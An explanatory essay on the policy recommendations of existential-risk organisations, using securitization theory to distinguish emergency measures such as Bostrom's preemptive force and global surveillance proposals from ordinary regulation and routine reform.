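# What existential-risk organisations recommend to governments

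## The organisations, and how to tell an emergency measure from ordinary reform

Existential-risk organisations are research centres, think tanks and campaign groups that work on the possible causes of human extinction and global catastrophe. Many advise governments. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or severe harm to a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. A nuclear war that killed a third of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors could never rebuild. British policy papers often use the term "extreme risks" instead, meaning high-impact risks with potentially global reach.

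Existential-risk organisations' advice to governments ranges from appointing a senior official for risk to banning a technology worldwide. Much of it looks like routine administrative reform, but some security scholars worry that talk of human survival leads governments toward emergency powers, whatever the speakers intend. Judging whether a proposal is an emergency measure or ordinary reform requires some knowledge of who is making it and a fairly exact definition of an emergency measure.

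### Who the organisations are

University centres came first. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its long-serving researchers, describes its funding. Up to 2016, about 60% came from the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary school that James Martin endowed within the university. The reinsurance company Amlin gave about 20% and wanted to know whether insurers' reliance on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe risk could endanger the whole industry. Private donors gave the rest. The foundation Open Philanthropy then became the main funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI never spent a large part of the second grant, because the philosophy faculty that housed it had little capacity for hiring and later froze hiring.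 FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after the faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts.

FHI's staff wrote mostly for academics, but they also spoke to officials. At least eight of them presented to the British parliament. Bostrom addressed a meeting at the United Nations in 2015, and Allan Dafoe, who led the institute's work on AI governance, spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Several junior researchers worked in government on secondment.

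Sandberg describes the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge as a sibling of FHI. The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. It too depends on donors. One of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had given it over $200,000 by June 2022, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. CSER reports that European, Asian and American governments, technology companies and the United Nations have sought its expertise. It also helped organise workshops at the Vatican that fed into a papal encyclical on the environment.

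Policy think tanks do less original research and spend more of their time with officials. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has its offices in Whitehall, among the British ministries, and describes its service to government as "extra hands". Its founders thought that urgent work constantly kept civil servants from important work. CLTR's list of extreme risks includes pandemics, whether natural or engineered with the help of AI, and the gradual handover of important decisions to AI systems. It also lists nuclear weapons and extreme climate change, but does not currently focus on them. CLTR holds that "relatively small and inexpensive changes" would do much to reduce the danger, which reads more like a case for ordinary reform than for emergency measures.

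Other think tanks address other governments and international bodies. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a small American organisation that studies catastrophic risks of all kinds. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance works from Geneva, mainly with diplomats and the United Nations system. Global Shield lobbies national governments to prepare for all kinds of catastrophe together instead of one hazard at a time.

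Campaign groups want to change what the public and legislators demand, as well as what officials know. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised conferences on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, both of which Sandberg calls influential. It also makes grants, and researchers at FHI received $1.8 million from the first round. ControlAI, based in London, presses lawmakers to prevent the development of superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at all relevant intellectual tasks.

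The boundaries between these kinds of organisation are loose, since people and grants move freely between them and they write reports together. The field also relies heavily on funding from wealthy individuals and philanthropic foundations, so outsiders can fairly ask whose priorities the advice reflects. But none of these organisations can pass a law or declare an emergency, so they need governments to carry out what they recommend.

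### How an issue becomes an emergency

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea most fully in a 1998 book. Their approach is called the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where Buzan and Wæver worked. They argued against colleagues who wanted to extend the word "security" to poverty, human rights and the environment, because they worried that using the word would bring in the state and its emergency powers.

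Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the steps of securitization. An actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, declares that something valuable faces destruction. The valuable thing, which theorists call the referent object, is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or an ecosystem. The actor then argues that ordinary rules cannot cope with the danger, and demands extraordinary measures such as war, special powers or the suspension of civil rights. This is a securitizing move, and it becomes a securitization if a relevant audience, perhaps the voters or a handful of other powerful people, accepts both the danger and the remedy.

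Terrorism is the standard illustration. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year, and governments handle them with speed limits and road budgets. After September 2001 many governments treated terrorism as a threat to society itself, and large surveillance programmes and long wars followed. Road safety in this scheme is a political issue: it takes up public money and official decisions, but people argue about it under the usual rules. A securitized issue has left those rules behind. (There are also non-political issues, which hardly anyone in public life bothers with. Human extinction was arguably one of these for most of history.)

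An existential-risk organisation can provide the language for a securitizing move, but it rarely has the standing to complete one alone, so it has to persuade someone who does. Alarming words are weak evidence of what policy will follow, even though the Copenhagen School recognises securitization by the phrase "existential threat". Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, studied international debates on climate change, where apocalyptic images are common. They found that the images rarely led to exceptional measures and that the response was mostly risk management.

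Olaf Corry called that other outcome "riskification". In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), he argued that treating something as a risk is a different process from treating it as a threat, not a milder version of it. He used "threat" for a direct cause of harm and "risk" for the conditions that make harm possible. With a new disease, for instance, infected passengers on an incoming flight are a threat, and a government might respond by closing the airport. Hospitals with no spare beds, or laboratories with poor containment, are conditions under which a future outbreak could become a disaster. There is no enemy to repel, and the sensible ways to improve such conditions are slow.

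*Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) explains that securitization calls for defending a valued object against an outside threat, while riskification calls for making the object itself less vulnerable and easier to govern. Riskification typically relies on precaution, preparedness, adaptation and resilience, and it replaces emergency action with long-term programmes, many of them permanent.

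Permanence can also be a danger. An emergency is at least supposed to end, but a precautionary programme can continue indefinitely because the possibility of harm never quite goes away. Corry said in 2012 that risk politics has its own dangers, and this one came up again in a later argument about human survival.

### Security for humanity, and who would provide it

Most existential-risk researchers used the word "security" without asking what it committed them to. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, was the first to apply securitization theory to existential risk and to argue for securitizing it. *Existential Security* (Sears 2020) starts from dangers of human origin that could cause at least the collapse of civilisation and at most extinction. Governments have two established ways of thinking about security. National security protects the state, and human security,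 an idea that the United Nations took up in the 1990s, protects individuals. Sears found both inadequate. National security could even make matters worse. For example, states acquire nuclear weapons to protect themselves, but endanger everyone by doing so. Sears proposed a third framework, existential security, which protects humankind.

After Sears died in March 2023, Lecavalier and Stiles noted in *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* (2023) that the article was still the most cited in their series.

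Sears kept the rest of the Copenhagen scheme, including its exceptional measures. The Copenhagen School had mostly warned against securitization, but Sears thought humanity suffered from too little of it. In his 2022 doctoral thesis, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, he tried to explain why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind. His cases were the attempt to place atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. He argued that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, because no world authority can speak for humanity, and that these powers put national security first when they fear one another more than they fear the common danger.

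Later writers have applied the idea mainly to nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, concludes that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. This is a considerable concession, because it relies on the national security framework that Sears hoped to replace.

The most direct reply to Sears is *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), which CSER researcher Tom Hobson co-wrote. Hobson and Corry credit Sears with making explicit what the rest of the field had left vague, but they object to nearly every step of the argument.

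One objection to protecting "humanity" is that somebody has to say what it is and what it needs, and past definitions of the human have left people out, sometimes by classing them with nature as savages. Even when everybody is included, treating humanity as a single endangered species hides the differences between rich and poor, and how much people differ in their exposure to extreme risks and their contribution to them. The objection seems strongest where one body would act for the whole world, as a global police force would. It is much weaker against a national government that revises its own pandemic plan, because voters can remove that government.

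Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks like threats. Securitization theory was built around threats, which are specific and close at hand, but Sears and others in the field also apply it to risks, which can be distant and uncertain. If the mere possibility of harm can justify emergency action, nearly anything can, and for as long as anyone likes. Hobson and Corry grant that bringing risk into security policy may help countries prepare, but they fear it could also spread security measures further than anybody originally wanted. Their leading example is Bostrom's 2019 argument for worldwide surveillance and preventive policing, which Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp had already criticised in 2021.

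Sears also assumed that the logic of security stays the same when the thing being protected is the planet rather than a nation. Hobson and Corry doubt this, because that logic developed around sovereign states, especially in the United States after 1940, and may still reflect how those states behave. Whoever declares a planetary emergency also chooses the remedy, and today that would probably be the governments and experts who already hold most of the power. The result would be a "global security elite" that pursued its own interests in the name of humankind.

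This is a serious worry. Hobson and Corry give reasons to expect the danger, but they discuss academic writing and theories of security, and do not examine what the organisations have asked governments to do. A field could easily contain one alarming philosophical paper and a hundred requests for better risk assessments. Settling the matter requires going through the recommendations one at a time and sorting them consistently.

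### Two questions and three classes

Two questions are enough to identify an emergency measure. One is whether the government would have to suspend its ordinary procedures to adopt it. Ordinarily, a government acts through a vote, a budget, a ratified treaty or powers it already holds, with the usual room for debate, court review and repeal. The Copenhagen School uses this distinction to separate political issues from securitized ones.

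The other question, about the measure's content, is whether most people would accept it in ordinary times, when no such threat was in view. It comes from the security scholar Rita Floyd, who has developed a theory of when securitization is morally permissible. In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd is chiefly concerned with measures that "most reasonable persons would ordinarily" find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence involved. Looking only at procedure would miss some of these, since a legislature can follow its normal rules and still vote for terrible things.

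Using the two questions together to sort policy proposals into three classes is this reference's own approach. Neither Floyd nor the Copenhagen School does this.

An exceptional measure is one that suspends normal procedure, or that overrides rights or sovereignty in a way most people would ordinarily reject. For example, a cabinet that fears an engineered virus might bypass parliament, send soldiers into every private laboratory that handles DNA, and detain the staff without charge. Either bypassing parliament or treating the laboratories and their staff this way would be enough to make the order exceptional.

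Restrictive regulation sets binding limits on what firms, researchers or states may do, and governments adopt it through ordinary lawmaking or treaty-making. A law might require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check each order against a list of dangerous pathogens. Sellers would lose some money and customers. But a legislature would have debated the law, a later one could repeal it, and most people already accept comparable controls on explosives and medicines.

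Routine institutional reform changes offices, budgets, plans, assessments or advisory bodies within existing powers. Many governments keep a risk register, a list of the main risks to the country with estimates of how likely and damaging each one is. If a government adds engineered pandemics to its register and hires two analysts to maintain the entry, nobody outside the civil service has to do anything differently. This separates routine reform from restrictive regulation, which also passes the two questions.

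Critics are more likely to misclassify preparedness planning than any other work, because its subject is emergencies. Officials stockpile masks, rehearse a response to a failed harvest or decide in advance which minister would take charge if the power grid went down. They do this in normal times, out of normal budgets, and most people expect them to. In Corry's terms, it works on the conditions that make harm possible. It may also reduce the demand for exceptional measures later, since a government with spare hospital beds has less reason to confine people to their homes. Sometimes a plan comes with a law that gives ministers special powers for use in a future crisis. The planning is still routine, but the powers need to be judged on their own content, as if the government were using them now.

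How the Covid-19 lockdowns are classified depends on where one draws the line. Morsut and Engen count them as riskification because authorities explained the measures openly and the public largely regarded them as legitimate. By the two questions, a lockdown is an exceptional measure, because hardly anyone would agree to a general stay-at-home order in an ordinary year. Public consent during a crisis does not change that classification, since in the Copenhagen account such consent is what makes a securitization succeed.

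Labelling a measure as an emergency measure or an ordinary reform also does not settle whether it is right. Floyd holds that exceptional measures can be permissible if, among other conditions, the threat is real, the expected good outweighs the harm, and less harmful alternatives are less likely to succeed. Routine reforms are not necessarily good either, since many achieve nothing.

The content question is also inexact. "Most people" raises the same difficulty that Hobson and Corry find in "humanity", because opinion differs between countries and changes over time. It is probably fairest to ask about the people the measure would affect, including those outside the country that adopts it. Asking the proposers will not help much because, as the criminologist Ian Loader remarks in the same symposium, people who securitize an issue commonly deny doing so.

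The two questions most often have different answers when the measure is a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop or hold an entire class of weapons. Although that limit is sweeping, it counts as restrictive regulation because governments negotiated it, parliaments approved it, and few people want the weapons back. Another treaty could pass through the same parliaments with the same debates and still allow its members to bomb a laboratory in a country that never signed. That treaty would be an exceptional measure because its content is drastic, even though its procedure was ordinary. A single draft can also contain both kinds of provision, such as routine inspections in one article and the use of force in another, and each provision then has to be classified separately.

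## Force and surveillance in the founding papers, 2002–2021

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) brought the term "existential risk" into use and gave the field its first policy recommendations. It surveyed the ways humanity might end and closed with five proposals, which Bostrom called tentative. Most of them are ordinary when judged by the two questions about procedure and content. One unusual proposal is that states stay ready to attack a country that refuses to control a dangerous technology.

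### Five recommendations from 2002

Bostrom asked for more research, and for more public awareness so that people could debate countermeasures. He complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about human extinction. Paying for research is routine institutional reform, and he thought even a million dollars would make a vast difference.

Bostrom also wanted an international framework. Lower existential risk is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they contributed, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. A ban in most countries also achieves little if a less scrupulous one carries on. He did not specify whether the framework would only share costs, which would be routine reform, or bind its members to limits, which would be restrictive regulation.

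Bostrom thought some programmes could reduce particular risks directly and cheaply. He suggested more money for asteroid surveys, and a public watchdog that could commission outside reviews of hazardous physics experiments before they ran. Against pandemics he proposed disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and rehearsals of emergency quarantine. Nearly all of this is preparedness planning, and the watchdog is routine too, because it could order a review but not stop an experiment. He also listed counter-terrorism, which fits a little awkwardly with the other measures because counter-terrorism after 2001 is the standard example of securitization. In a note he explained that he had written the passage before September 2001, that American defence priorities had since moved in the direction he recommended, and that he favoured going further.

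"Differential technological development" is his name for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biology it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He preferred this to relying on bans because he thought any technology with large commercial value was probably impossible to stop. Funding vaccines is routine, but holding back a technology by law is restrictive regulation. He also wanted to speed up superintelligence, which he hoped would help with the other dangers, and surveillance, which would make rules easier to enforce. He wanted citizens to be able to monitor the surveillance agencies too.

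The exceptional proposal is headed "Retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". Bostrom reasoned that consensus among states is slow and often impossible, so a powerful state or a coalition might have to act without it.

Bostrom's example is molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical ability to build objects with atomic precision. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has just made a general assembler, a device that can build many kinds of structure from a design, some chemicals and a supply of energy. He also assumes that tiny self-copying machines able to destroy the biosphere are much easier to make than any defence against them. Designs for these machines may already be on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind because most of the research is public. Sooner or later a hostile state, a hate group or a lone individual would release one. In his view, the only option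 is to stop assemblers from spreading until a defence exists.

He hoped most countries would accept temporary limits on the use of assemblers, along with thorough monitoring. The coalition would pressure the rest and, if all persuasion failed, threaten or use force. He wrote that the usual prohibition on violating sovereignty "is overridden in this case". In his view, a government that went ahead without adequate regulation would be committing an act of aggression, even if it had attacked nobody.

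Bostrom set limits on the use of force. It would be allowed only if persuasion had failed and inaction had a high probability of leading to existential catastrophe. The intervention should be "no greater than is necessary" to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. He also suggested compensating the people of the attacked country, many of whom would bear little or no blame. Floyd later set similar conditions for permissible securitization. But Bostrom did not say who would decide whether the probability was high enough or persuasion had failed, and in his scenario it would most likely be the coalition preparing to attack.

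One could object that he asked only for readiness, which sounds like preparedness planning. But the power he wanted states to hold in reserve was a preemptive strike on a country that has attacked nobody, which is exceptional on content. He also asked for something in the present. He wanted the public to accept the moral case ahead of time, because democracies hesitate to act before they have seen a disaster and this disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. In the Copenhagen School's terms, he wanted to prepare the audience. (Some proposals for AI treaties, two decades later, also back ordinary rules with force against countries that stay out.)

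### Posner's cost-benefit case

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, arrived at a similar mixture in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He multiplied the harm from a disaster by its yearly probability and compared the result with what governments spent on prevention.

Asteroids were the easy case, and Posner made the routine recommendation that governments should spend more. As Stone (2005) explains in *Anti-Prognostication*, Posner took a yearly chance of 1 in 250,000 that an impact would kill 1.5 billion people and valued each life at $2 million. That gives an expected loss of $12 billion a year, while the world was spending about $3.9 million a year on detection.

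Posner then tried the method on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, where physicists on Long Island smash gold nuclei together. A few people had worried that the collisions could produce "strangelets", particles that might convert the Earth into a small, dense ball of strange matter. Posner put the collider's costs at $1.7 billion and its benefits at $2.1 billion, so at first it looked worthwhile. Then he priced human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed a yearly risk of one in ten million, which added about $500 million to the costs over ten years. He therefore thought the collider should close, at least for a time. Parson (2007) pointed out in *The Big One* that small changes in such numbers reverse the answer. If the risk is one in 500 million, an upper bound from a European assessment, the added cost is only $10 million and the collider's benefits still exceed its costs.

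Posner's institutional proposals were mostly ordinary. Quirk (2006) lists a science court, a centre for assessing and responding to catastrophes, an international environmental agency, a bioweapons agency and a risk review for new projects. Posner also favoured a tax on greenhouse gas emissions.

Posner went much further on bioterrorism. Parson reports that he abandoned his calculations here and argued directly for tighter limits on scientific and civil liberties. He considered restricting what foreign students could study, among other limits. According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), the web page for a radio interview with him, he was also open to torturing people to root out terrorists. Torture is an exceptional measure under any procedure, whereas controls on research can be restrictive regulation if a legislature adopts them in the usual way.

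Parson found the argument one-sided because Posner scolded civil libertarians for ignoring the threat but, in Parson's view, failed to notice that advocates of security had given nobody reason to trust them with other people's freedom. Parson thought some tightening might be justified but was deeply sceptical about who could be trusted to decide on it. A libertarian review, Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), dismissed the book as an attempt to scare readers into accepting bigger government. Stone read Posner more mildly, as making hypothetical proposals to prompt discussion, not immediate action. Bostrom's defenders can say much the same about his later work.

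### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) extended the reasoning of the nanotechnology case to technology in general. It compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributed the absence of a black ball so far to luck, and noted that a technology cannot be un-invented.

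To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changed one fact about physics. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagined instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Keeping the method secret would fail because other physicists would discover it, and governments could hardly confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

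The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing highly illegal things, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few want to cause destruction. Bostrom counted as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. By the definitions used here, that is a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one, so his case for drastic measures also covers events much less severe than extinction.

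He distinguished four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly damaging act | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
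| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and well-meaning users cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that produces strangelets |

Bostrom then considered four ways to make such a world stable. One was to restrict technological development. He thought a general halt was unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. But he supported holding back particular lines of work, such as bioweapons and the use of lasers to enrich uranium.

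Another route is to change what people want. This could help when only a few governments hold the dangerous weapon, since changing the attitudes of two or three might be enough. It does little against weapons that anyone can make, because with some of these a single remaining attacker would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom guessed that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

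That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Policing would deal with individuals, and governance with states, including those that declined to police their citizens. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, he argued, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary controls. He likened a state that refused them on grounds of personal freedom or constitutional privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

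Bostrom imagines very intensive policing as a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could misuse such a system.

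Bostrom assumed the price in his well-known cost figure rather than estimating it. He wrote that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output. With nearly eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He suggested that at this price the system might pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

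The freedom tag is exceptional because of its content, however a government introduced it. Bostrom thought it could arrive without any emergency, as people gradually accepted more monitoring because it was convenient. Each step would then look procedurally ordinary, and the result could be recognised as exceptional only by its content. If people grew used to the cameras, even the content would no longer seem exceptional.

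### A recommendation or a trade-off?

Bostrom concluded that his reflections give a "pro tanto reason to support strengthening surveillance capabilities and preventive policing systems". A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something but can be outweighed, and he said he had not settled whether these measures would be desirable once everything was considered. He wrote in his discussion, "This paper offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments." He regarded the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false. The dangers he listed include despots who could no longer be overthrown and a world government that fell into the wrong hands.

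A box on the first page, headed "Policy Implications", goes further. It says that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to handle such inventions. In some scenarios, it adds, the system "would need to be in place before the technology is invented". The final paragraph asks anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that "fundamental changes in those domains may be the only way" to achieve general protection.

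Bostrom's most important argument is against waiting until a black ball comes into view, because the warning might last only days or hours, while the surveillance system would take years to build. He considered building it early and leaving it mostly unused, admitted that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and wrote that "it might be worth accepting that risk". Unlike an ordinary conditional recommendation, his argument would have a government act before it could know whether the condition held. Anyone who finds the hypothesis fairly likely therefore has a reason to start building now, even though Bostrom never told them to.

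His practical suggestions were much smaller. He thought it might be prudent to begin with partial solutions, such as tracking key laboratory materials, running background checks on staff in certain laboratories and making biotechnology suppliers verify their customers. He also mentioned better systems for whistleblowers and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. All of these are restrictive regulation or routine reform.

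My reading, in short, would be that the paper is a conditional argument with a strong lean.

### Why the field might lean toward drastic proposals

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, traced proposals like these to the field's thinking and membership. Both were insiders, Cremer at FHI and Kemp at CSER. They mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they found in Bostrom's work and in most of the widely read books on existential risk. Its supporters hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits, and believe that the best future is the one with the most total well-being and that effects on the far future usually matter most.

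Part of Cremer and Kemp's case concerns expected value, the worth of an outcome multiplied by its probability. They cite a low estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live if humanity stays on Earth. An action that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10<sup>10</sup> lives on average, more than everyone now alive. Almost any harm to living people looks small next to this, and the probability is usually a guess. Cremer and Kemp worried that others could use this reasoning to excuse atrocities, as Stalin used Marx, though they did not accuse their colleagues of wanting to commit any.

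They also thought that the field gave up too early on stopping dangerous technologies. If nobody can halt an invention that is too dangerous to leave in private hands, surveillance is nearly the only option left. As a counterexample, they pointed to weather warfare, which the United States tried in Vietnam and which a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed. This criticism is only partly fair to Bostrom, who rejected a general halt but supported narrower ones. But it does identify an assumption his conclusion relies on, because the more technologies governments can stop, the less they need surveillance.

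The argument about membership is that people with similar values tend to find the same risks acceptable, so a group of them may contain nobody who objects to an idea that would appal outsiders. Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, a few very rich donors paid for much of it, and analytic moral philosophers dominated its highest levels. Cremer and Kemp cited theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups solved problems more accurately than uniform groups whose members were individually better at solving them.

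This is a plausible mechanism, but there was little evidence that it had produced drastic proposals. Cremer and Kemp did not count the field's recommendations, and their leading examples of force and surveillance are the two papers discussed here, both by the same author. Two papers can show that the field tolerated such ideas and gave them prestige, but not how common the ideas were.

The danger also depends on how governments respond. Cremer and Kemp described a "Stomp Reflex", in which officials use a crisis to expand their own powers and hide them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. It responded to nuclear weapons, the nearest thing to an existential threat that governments have managed, by giving one person the authority to launch them and surrounding them with unprecedented secrecy. Cremer and Kemp also cited a study of natural disasters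 that found more deaths where the executive used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. That is only a correlation, and governments may use more powers when they expect more deaths.

Their remedy was democratic control. They wanted a more varied field, surveys of what people hope for from the future, and citizens' assemblies that would deliberate on policies to reduce risk. Recommendations would then need the approval of a wider group of ordinary citizens. They expected the public to reject extreme measures, and noted that citizens are often more cautious than their governments.

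I think that is right in calm times, but I am less certain about it after a disaster. Bostrom predicted that once a few great cities had been destroyed, people would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent suspects for every real plotter. If he was right, a vote held just after a disaster would be a poor safeguard, and the citizens' assemblies would need to settle the limits beforehand. The requirement also seems excessive for routine reforms, such as adding an entry to a risk register. It makes most sense for exceptional measures, where the people affected have the most to lose.

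### Philosophy or advice to governments

The best reply to these critics is that philosophers are supposed to ask what would follow if something terrible were true. On this view, Bostrom was exploring conditional arguments in journals, not recommending that governments use freedom tags.

Cremer and Kemp anticipated the reply in a footnote, pointing out that the 2019 paper appeared in a policy journal and set out its policy implications, and that Bostrom had promoted the idea in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views, a popular podcast and a magazine article. These facts show that he wanted a large audience, but not that he asked a government to adopt the system. A democratic debate about the idea would also require explaining it to the public.

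Some of their wording is also too strong. They called surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", although he had declined to say whether he favoured it overall. When they quoted his 2002 sentence about aggression, they cut the words "in the absence of sufficient regulation", which limit the governments it applies to. Their summary just before the quotation does mention a failure to control the technology by treaty, so a careful reader would not be badly misled. Hobson and Corry's reading of the 2019 paper as an argument for worldwide surveillance needs the same qualification.

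The reply works fairly well for 2019 but less well for 2002, when Bostrom recommended readiness for preemptive action, in the imperative and under a heading about policy. That paper made the use of force conditional, but it called unconditionally for readiness and for the public to accept the moral case in advance. He was advising states in general, even though he published in a small journal about future technology and attached no draft law or budget.

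The reply also does not make the content harmless, since someone with more authority could still act on a hypothetical argument. But the measures in the 2019 paper that a government could adopt immediately are background checks for laboratory staff and identity checks on people who buy biotechnology supplies.

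## The first reports written for governments, 2014–2019

Bostrom's papers advised states in general. By the time the second appeared in 2019, colleagues at Oxford and Cambridge had been writing for particular officials for several years, and their recommendations were much milder.

Contact with governments began with meetings such as a one-day workshop in July 2008, which the Future of Humanity Institute helped run. It covered how governments, especially the British one, could make society more resilient to catastrophes. The Oxford Martin School's *Policy Foresight Programme* (2008) records the workshop. In 2014 the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser included a chapter on existential risk in an official report. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh count this among the field's early policy steps.

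A more ambitious request came from the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, whose February 2015 report *12 Risks with infinite impact* described the problems as apparently insurmountable "without an international body with decision-making mandate". The foundation was still looking for a model for such a body. It would count as restrictive regulation if it bound only states that had joined by treaty, but as exceptional if it had power over states that never agreed.

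A year later, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* for the same foundation, surveying the main dangers and suggesting who should act on them. Largely the same team then wrote *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017) for the Global Priorities Project, with funding from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The Global Priorities Project was a joint venture of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same movement.

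### Why countries would spend too little

The case for involving diplomats was mostly economic. Bostrom had called lower existential risk a global public good in 2002, and the Global Priorities Project developed the argument. A country that reduces the risk pays the whole cost but receives only its own share of the benefit.

Suppose a disease-monitoring scheme costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. A country with 1% of the world's people would get only $1 billion of the benefit, so it would lose money by paying for the scheme alone. A country with 20% would get $20 billion, so it should pay even if no other country does. By this argument, countries will spend too little rather than nothing, and the largest countries have the least excuse for not paying.

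Most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction have not been born and cannot vote, so even a perfectly coordinated world might spend too little on it. The project also blamed two habits of thought. People judge how important a danger is by how easily they can recall an example, and there is no example of human extinction to recall. People also respond weakly to the scale of a harm. In a 1992 study, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88.

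A government can solve a public-goods problem within its own country by taxing everybody, but no authority can do the same to states, and each may refuse to join a treaty. Bostrom had argued from this premise for readiness to use force against states that refused. The Global Priorities Project pointed instead to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that came into force in 1989. Nearly every state ratified it, although no central body enforced it, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by the middle of the century. The project conceded that many existential risks may be much harder to deal with. The public-goods argument shows only that countries need to cooperate, and doesn't settle what they may do to a country that refuses.

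Two years before Bostrom described the freedom tag, the team also listed permanent global totalitarianism among the existential risks and warned that better surveillance technology could help such a regime last.

### From more than 100 proposals to three

In February 2016, twenty academics and policymakers from five countries met at Oxford for two days to identify concrete objectives achievable within five to ten years. Researchers at the two Oxford organisations had mostly settled the broader aims beforehand. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the participants produced more than 140 objectives, and the lists from different groups overlapped so little that there were probably many more to find.

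They then ranked the objectives for impact and for tractability, meaning how easy it would be to make progress. Three came out on top:

- a series of side events on existential risk at meetings such as the World Economic Forum in Davos;
- a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies;
- international planning for engineered pandemics.

Participants tended to prefer "capacity building", such as more research or greater awareness, to measures that would reduce a risk directly. They often gave lower ratings to proposals like persuading a large country to hold six months of food and fertiliser. The institute acknowledged that this preference might reflect the participants' own expertise.

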